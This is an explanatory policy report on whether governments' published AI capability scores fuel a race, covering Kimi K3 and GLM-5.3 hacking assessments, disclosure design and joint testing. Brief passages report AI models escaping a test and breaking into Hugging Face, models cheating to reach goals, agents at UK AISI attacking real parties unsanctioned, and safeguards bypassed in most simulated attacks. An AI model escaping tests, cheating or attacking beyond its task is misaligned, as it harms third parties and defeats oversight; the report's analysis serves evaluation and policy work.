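Cutting corners would only hurt the state at m = 1, but at m = 6 or 20 the state gains from it, and its rival has the same incentive.

In this model, disclosure leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to take more risks if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when races are highly decisive. In their main example, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, publishing capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. They therefore favor disclosure in new fields and at early stages of research, when a little extra effort may achieve nothing. They favor secrecy near the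 end of a race, or in an established field where effort reliably produces results.

A related analysis, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, supports the idea that a wide gap between rivals can discourage risk-taking. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take less care, because each state's precautions protect it from only part of the danger. This describes AI better than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since many companies release powerful systems.

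Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it rises as research becomes predictable, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb, and the United States was spending heavily.

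Since 2012, AI companies have raised their scores fairly reliably by adding data and computing power, which suggests a high m. But companies a few months behind the leader still find customers, so losing may hurt them much less than either model assumes. These two facts point in opposite directions, so a government can't tell from the mathematics alone whether its leaderboard is dangerous.

### The missile gap

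The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is the standard example of ignorance, rather than information, driving an arms build-up. On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States but had very few ways to check.

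Bird and Bird, two former CIA analysts who worked on Soviet military issues, reconstruct the dispute in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. They report that the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, produced the highest estimates. The table combines their figures with those in two formerly secret documents that the State Department has published, Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* and Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

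| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Early joint estimate by US agencies | 140 to 200 |
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Even the last US estimate of Soviet missiles was too high. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

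By then the United States had already reacted to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Bird and Bird describe the gap as "merely a product of ignorance". Khrushchev may have hoped that an impressive lead would persuade the Americans to give up, as a large public lead does in the mathematical models. But he had no such lead, and the Americans' fear of being behind led them to build more.

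Ignorance explains only part of the reaction, because the 1957 missile test and Sputnik were real achievements that the Soviet Union announced to the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of the opposite danger, in which two close rivals learn where they stand from a public demonstration. President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry to launch a satellite, but he gave the work new priority after Sputnik, and the United States launched its first one four months later.

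The missile gap also fits the model only loosely. In the model, a state doesn't know its rival's exact capability but knows the range of possibilities. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev was giving the Americans false information about that range. The case is therefore better evidence that claims nobody can check are harmful than that secrecy in general is. Bird and Bird also describe faster spending, not weaker precautions, so the build-up was not necessarily a race in the strict sense.

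Reconnaissance corrected the estimates of Soviet missiles. To disprove the missile gap, analysts needed pictures of every likely missile site in the Soviet Union. American U-2 spy planes photographed the main test sites but couldn't cover most of the places where missiles might be. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviet Union objected. In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

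Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing, but the dispute continued for months. A memo published by the Office of the Historian shows that estimates of the number of Soviet missiles ready for launch in mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125 shortly before the September revision. The Air Force rejected the revised estimate and maintained that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers.

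Better information didn't end the American build-up. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with giving officials a sounder basis for buying weapons in 1962 and 1963. Yet by 1967 the United States had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman missiles and another 656 on submarines. McNamara (1967), then secretary of defense, said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". With that rule he could justify a large force whatever the satellite images showed. The United States might have built more without the images, but that can't be tested.

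The September estimate was Top Secret, but it still corrected the views of the officials who chose which weapons to buy. The missile gap is therefore a strong argument for measuring a rival independently but a weaker one for publishing the result. Publication matters more when the people acting on exaggerated claims are voters, investors or members of Congress who don't see secret reports. In the late 1950s, politicians and newspapers used selective leaks of the estimates, which made the public debate worse.

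### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

AI developers also publish flattering numbers about themselves, but outsiders can check many of those numbers. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and advertised its hacking scores. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and just ahead of leading systems from Anthropic (83.8) and OpenAI (83.6). On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score but still trailed the best American systems.

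Z.ai did not release the weights that day. It said the system had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned, and it wanted to strengthen the protections first. In the meantime, only trusted partners could use GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The German site KIberblick reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai missed the date it had given and released the weights on August 28.

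*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai that had publicly cited safety as the reason for holding back weights. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring. When Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, later tested the released version, simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

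The same results gave Z.ai something to advertise and a reason to delay releasing the model's weights. A company concerned only with speed would have released them at once, so the delay is slight evidence against the idea that high scores always make developers less careful. But the delay lasted only two weeks, and Z.ai could promote GLM-5.3 throughout. A company can also attract attention by saying that its product is too powerful to release immediately. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to publicity.

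The American government's score can't have caused the delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, because CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking ability on September 17, 20 days after the release. Pressure from Beijing is possible, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major AI conference in China, shows no sign of it. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said there that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing weights.

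### An official answer within 72 hours

For 34 days after Z.ai's announcement, there was no CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability to compare with the company's own figures. In *Red Lines* (2026), published in June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already urged the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. According to CNAS, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by then, all weeks or months late.

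CAISI would have to work much faster to meet that deadline. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. CNAS says the department also waited to publish after the analyses were complete, and it could shorten that delay without faster testing.

Rushed tests can be badly wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute greatly underrated GLM-5.3 until it changed three settings. If it had published after the first run, it would have reported that a very capable hacking system was harmless. A wrong official score may do more damage than a company's boast because readers are more likely to believe it.

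CNAS wants the assessments to cover what Chinese systems can do, not only how far they trail American ones. It argues that relative rankings breed "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". A hospital needs to know whether criminals can download a system that could break into its network, and an American system's higher score doesn't make the hospital safer.

Reporting absolute ability might also reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the temptation to cut corners depends on the size of the lead. But readers can work out the lead if American systems take the same test. CNAS also shows little interest in calming the competition, since it describes Chinese AI as a growing threat and its 72-hour rule would apply only to Chinese systems.

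Any company or government can download and test an open-weight system, so keeping its abilities secret is not realistic. An official score adds credibility and attention, but little information that a rival couldn't find in a few weeks. It can also reassure the leader. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 much further behind the leading American systems than DeepSeek's own choice of tests did, and in both mathematical models, a leader that believes it is further ahead has less reason to cut corners.

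But foreign rivals can't test an unreleased American system, so an official score would give them new information about how close they are to matching it. Both models predict the most danger if the rivals turn out to be nearly level.

### Has an official score changed a decision?

Government testing has changed safety measures, but the clearest cases don't involve published scores. OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent after a private report from CAISI, and Chinese companies adjust their chatbots to pass a test whose individual results the regulator doesn't publish. Both cases are evidence that developers respond to governments that can help them or stop them from launching a product.

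The best evidence that a public ranking moved a budget comes from supercomputers, but the TOP500 list is private and ranks hardware.

CAISI's published scores have visibly affected political argument, since Lutnick and two House committees cited them when warning against relying on Chinese AI. But those warnings aren't evidence that anyone spent more money or released a system sooner. CNAS's account suggests the early reports didn't lead to sanctions either, since the US government imposed none on a Chinese AI developer between the first evaluation in September 2025 and June 2026.

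Nobody has yet shown that a published government score changed an AI budget, a release date or a safety decision. This lack of proof is only weak evidence that such scores have no effect. CAISI began publishing them only in September 2025, and a government can take more than a year to plan and pass a budget. Companies rarely explain how they choose a release date, and a company that skipped safety tests because of a rival's score would have good reason not to admit it.

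## How could a state test for danger without feeding a race?

A state could tell the public what an AI model can do and whether its safeguards work, and say less about which country is ahead. British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI had the material for such a report in July 2026, when they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download the model. The results included three findings, any of which could have been the headline.

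| | Finding | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5 | Who is ahead? |
| Threshold | Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Can it do this at all? |
| Safeguards | Kimi K3's protections didn't stop it from attempting attacks | Will it help an attacker? |

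UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on an imitation company network of about 20 computers. Nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The testers also gave the model initial access to the network. They concluded that, with those advantages, Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems".

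The two institutes opened their report with the ranking. The safeguard finding came further down the opening list, and the completed attack appeared only in the detailed results. AISI's one-line summary on its website was that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

### Which version people repeated

American officials used the ranking. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the assessment, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). In mathematical models of a race, a leader who feels secure has less reason to cut corners. Sacks instead took the American lead to mean that light regulation was working, and said the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules.

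Much of the press also led with the ranking. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that the results challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* had a similar headline but reported all three findings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in the think tank's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that the assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. The assessment's text gives no figure in months, though he may have estimated one from its chart of scores over time.

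TechInformed opened with the completed attack and explained that one success didn't show how reliably the model could break into real networks. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, led with the safeguards and the coming release. The article's subheading said the testers had found "no safeguards against offensive use", but they had reported only that the existing safeguards didn't prevent attacks during the tests.

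These few articles may not represent the coverage as a whole. But TechInformed and Park worked from the same document as everyone else, so journalists who looked could find the other versions of the story in it. The simplest reform would be to put the completed attack and the safeguard failure in the first lines of the report. Nobody has tested whether officials and the press would follow that emphasis.

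In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A government that publishes a warning would hope for this response, but there is no public evidence that the July assessment caused it.

### Thresholds or rankings

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a recommendation from France's AI evaluation institute that testers first work out which decision a result will inform, for whom, and what result would change that decision. A hospital deciding how urgently to repair its network needs to know whether a downloadable model can complete an attack. A trade official judging whether export controls are working needs to know how far behind China is, and can get that answer in a private report.

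A published threshold serves the hospital and gives a trailing developer no place to gain. It is harder to set than it looks, however. Suppose a state calls a model dangerous if it completes the simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would often escape:

Chance of no success in ten attempts = 0.9^10 = 35%

The same rule would flag about one in ten of the models that succeed only 1% of the time. To catch the 10% model with 95% certainty, the state would need 29 attempts:

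1 − 0.9^29 = 95%

UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. McGuire says Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens. At that price, 29 attempts that each used the full allowance would cost around $8,700, so money is no obstacle to getting a more reliable answer.

The choice of task can also change whether a model is judged dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the network attack, but on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, it gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average. A state that had set its threshold at full control on ExploitBench would have reported that Kimi K3 hadn't reached it.

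The most serious objection to a single threshold is that it hides differences that matter to defenders. By July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed the network attack, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Under a pass-or-fail rule they would get the same label as Kimi K3, and defenders would learn less from the label each time another model received it. Several levels would help, such as "completes the attack occasionally" and "completes it usually". But a country could then boast of being the first to reach a new level, and developers could aim to score just below one.

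The case for thresholds rests on reasoning about what readers need and on race models that nobody has tested on AI companies. The statistical methods for choosing the number of attempts are better supported.

### Models or countries

The text of the Kimi K3 assessment names two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but identifies the strongest models only as American. Leaving out those names prevents criminals from using the report to pick the best tool, but it also leaves a comparison between a Chinese company and the United States.

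The testers could have compared Kimi K3 with "the leading closed models", as UK AISI did in its study of how far open-weight models trail. For a defender, the important difference is that criminals can download Kimi K3 and remove its protections, and where the model was made doesn't affect an attack's chance of success.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) makes a similar but broader argument. In the week of the assessment, news emerged that OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Those models ran on American chips in an American data center, so a ban on Chinese AI would not have prevented the break-in. The article also cites UK AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

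Dropping the country labels would deprive governments of a public measure of national progress. It might also achieve little, because everyone in the field knows where Moonshot is based and newspapers would add the labels themselves. CAISI would need new instructions, since its duties include assessing "adversary" systems.

The text search contest TREC caused much less rivalry than the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which prints each machine's country. This is some evidence for leaving countries out of published results, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of naming countries.

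### Sealed or public test items

Developers can use a published test of a harmful skill to train models in that skill. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University released publicly, awards points for 16 abilities, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control. A developer could let a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and adjust it after each attempt to favor whatever scored higher. The partial points would make this easier, because the model would get useful feedback long before it could complete an attack. Training on a test of an ordinary skill such as translation mainly makes the score unreliable, but training on a hacking test could also make the model more dangerous. This risk is an inference from how companies train models, and UK AISI and CAISI didn't report that anyone had used ExploitBench this way.

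Sealed tests avoid that problem, but outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. Nine members of the international network of AI institutes found mistakes in a set of 79 hacking tasks when they tested AI agents together in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the model had to fetch a file from the internet, but the test computer couldn't reach it. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

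Those tasks were public, and several institutes read the logs. A single agency with a secret test might have reported that the models were worse at hacking than they were. To help prevent such errors, a second government could check the secret tasks. The agency could also publish tasks after it stops using them, if people could no longer learn anything dangerous from them.

Sealing a test is also difficult when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer may be able to see every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and evaluators both need privacy, and that current methods protect evaluators poorly. If the model is open-weight, a government can avoid this problem by running it on its own machines.

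Sealing a government's test protects its own measurements, and the evidence for this benefit is strong, since contamination has affected ordinary benchmarks for years. The claim that sealing also slows the spread of hacking skills is much more speculative, and critics can fairly reply that sealing one test does little while a university publishes a similar one.

### Full, tiered or delayed disclosure

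A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish most of what readers need to judge a result. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, document the method, name the model version tested, report uncertainty, and withhold only details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, similarly recommends that governments always share some categories of information with each other, never share others, and decide the rest case by case.

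A tiered report on Kimi K3 might tell the public only that the model could complete the attack and didn't refuse. Hospitals and power companies would also learn which steps the model completed easily, so that they could strengthen their defenses against those steps first. Only the developer and security agencies would see the full logs, because they amount to instructions for an attack.

How long to delay publishing test results depends on who can still act on them. If testers find a way around a closed model's safeguards, the company can fix them before the public hears about it. With an open-weight model, the time to act is before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. With Kimi K3, defenders had four days' warning.

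An agency could use tiers or delays to bury embarrassing results. The reported halt in American publication shows how easily this could happen, and during the missile gap officials leaked the secret estimates that suited them. A government could limit its discretion by announcing a publication date before testing starts, although it could still cite an urgent reason to miss the date.

Old results can mislead readers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often update their systems without giving outside testers access to reassess them. Published results should therefore include the exact version tested and an expiry date.

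Computer security has an established practice of delaying publication of a software flaw until the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent before either organization described them publicly, which is direct evidence that private warnings can work for AI. The suggestion for hospitals and power companies so far rests on an analogy with how security agencies share other threats.

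### Testing defenses alongside attacks

As in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the ranking doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from each model. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from the American models.

A state could report both a model's hacking ability without safeguards and what an attacker with limited time and money can get from the version on sale. Developers could improve the second result without making their models better at hacking. Reporting both would also make countries harder to rank, since the strongest model could be one of the safest to release.

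Testers must make sure that a safe result isn't just due to incompetence. The 2025 joint exercise included tasks in which an agent might leak private information. One model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English, but when the Canadian testers examined its work, they found that it was worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi and often failed halfway through, rather than being more careful. They expected such models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A test can distinguish safety from incompetence by also checking whether the model can do harmless tasks of the same difficulty.

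Open-weight models pose a harder problem because users can remove their protections. In October 2026 AISI reported on one such protection, in which a developer filters dangerous material out of the data before training. Tests on models that work with proteins showed that the filtering was effective but further training could undo it. A state should therefore test an open-weight model's safeguards after trying to remove them, which takes more time and expertise.

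A state could also test defenses. The simulated network had no security staff or monitoring software. Adding them would show whether ordinary precautions stop Kimi K3. A hospital can take those precautions whatever Moonshot does. DARPA's second hacking contest, which paid more for repairing a flaw than for proving it existed, is evidence that a government can design a test around defense. But it doesn't prove that defenders gained more from the research than attackers did, since the same systems also found flaws.

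Publishing safeguard results is the design choice with the best evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their protections after government tests. The results of those tests were private, however, so the effect of publishing them is less certain.

### Separating the tester from the promoter

The British and American testing institutes both belong to ministries that also support the technology industry. In a single sentence, CAISI (2026) promised both to promote excellent measurement and to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. A reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder which aim CAISI had in mind when it chose its tests.

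Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways to organize the work of creating a test:

| Who creates the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Can use classified information and is independent of AI companies | Expensive, and does little to develop outside expertise |
| An institute with hired experts | Adds specialized skills | Takes effort to coordinate |
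| Outside groups with grants | Can experiment, and can check one another's results | Less oversight |
| The AI company | Knows the model best | Has an interest in a good result |

One proposal is to decide who should run each test by criteria that include the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the risk and the access a tester needs. A test of whether a model can help someone engineer a pathogen may belong inside the government. Outsiders without security clearance can write many other biology questions, such as how well a model solves problems in routine laboratory work. The proposal relies partly on nine case studies of auditing in other industries, where public bodies tended to do more of the auditing if the risks were high and the information was sensitive. But too much public involvement could make the system less efficient.

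In the table, "independence" means independence from companies. Thurnherr and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover an institute that has no stake in any one company but wants its country's industry to win.

Other proposals add a separate overseer. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) recommends a European body that would set standards, approve outside evaluators and audit the evaluations of companies and of the EU's own AI Office. The recommendation follows an earlier proposal for a body modeled on the American board that inspects the accountants of public companies. A European body of this kind could have asked UK AISI and CAISI why they opened with a national comparison.

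An overseer needs access to AI models as well as a charter. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe a model may lose access or face legal threats. A new agency that depends on companies' goodwill might be less independent than an old one with a legal right to enter. An overseer would also need very secure computers. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, which a small nonprofit might not have noticed. AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted to attack others through the software they rely on.

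NIST's record is the best argument that separation may be unnecessary. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, yet it ranked Chinese companies first in its face recognition tests when their error rates were lowest, even after the department had blacklisted some of them. It published the rules in advance and ran every company's software through the same procedure. A fixed procedure may protect a test better than moving it to a separate body, although NIST had not then been told to assess adversaries. The proposals for separate bodies rest mostly on analogy with accounting and other industries, and no country has tried one for dangerous AI capabilities.

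### Could rivals test together?

Governments that distrusted each other more than Washington and Beijing do today built a shared way to detect nuclear explosions. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from NATO countries, the Soviet bloc and neutral states. Their governments disagreed about whether to ban underground tests, but the scientists left that question to diplomats and worked out which stations a worldwide network would need, how to record tremors in a common format and how to combine the data. They held a large trial in 1984 and two more in the 1990s, and the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty grew out of their work.

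Under the seismologists' plan, shared data centers would calculate when, where and how strongly the ground had shaken, and each government would decide for itself whether the cause was a bomb. A government could use the data without accepting a rival's verdict.

The United States and the Soviet Union went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit. Much of the dispute was about method. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size registered about 0.4 units higher on the magnitude scale. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive power. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to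 a Soviet test would therefore overestimate it:

10^(0.4 / 0.75) = 3.4 times too large

A legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 510 kilotons. In August 1988 Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans measured one in Soviet Kazakhstan. The two governments agreed on new rules for measurement and ratified the treaty in 1990. The experiment helped make that possible, as did better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev.

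AI testers have a similar problem with method, even when they are allies. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
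| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and logs and found that the mathematics scores differed because of how each program picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. The reading scores differed because the Americans had chosen to spend more time on their instructions and to ask the model to reason step by step. If two rivals had each published one of these scores for the same model, each could have accused the other of cheating.

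The second exercise covered ten languages and required 6,000 newly translated prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the hacking part of the third exercise, in 2025, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues report that removing a single tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process also made almost no difference.

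Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a large effect on one model. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the model tried more than twice as many different commands, but its average score on one set of tasks fell by 39%. The change barely affected the other model. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models. Readers can catch the error because the network published the full analysis.

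On about half the tasks in that set, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two countries that each made a single attempt could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is good evidence that testers must agree on the number of attempts and the settings before they compare results. In the third exercise, the network hid the names of the models and said that scores were not the main point, so nobody had a ranking to publicize.

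China isn't a member, and the United States didn't take part in the third exercise, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. The exercises show that allies can find where their methods differ, but they don't show that rivals would.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of joint safety work between rivals. Such work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose military secrets, or let the other side plant a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues think that common protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI may be the most suitable areas for cooperation. Testing whether AI can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is riskier, because the questions can reveal what a government knows. The paper is carefully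 reasoned but doesn't test actual cooperation. Robert Trager co-wrote this paper, the comparison of ways to create tests and one of the race models, so the three are not independent.

By that reasoning, American and Chinese testers could begin where the allies did, with school mathematics on a model that anyone can download. They could check whether they get the same score, and the answers would reveal no secrets. They could then agree on how many attempts to allow in a hacking test and how to report safeguards, while each side kept its own questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, as a precedent for such precautions. The country being observed could inspect the plane first or insist on supplying its own.

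The seismic precedent is weaker for closed models. Shock waves from a bomb cross borders, but a government can't measure an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Explosive power also has an agreed unit, while experts still argue about which tasks make a model dangerous. The seismologists had 20 years between their first meeting and the treaty, which still hasn't entered into force, whereas Moonshot announced the successor to Kimi K3 after about three months.
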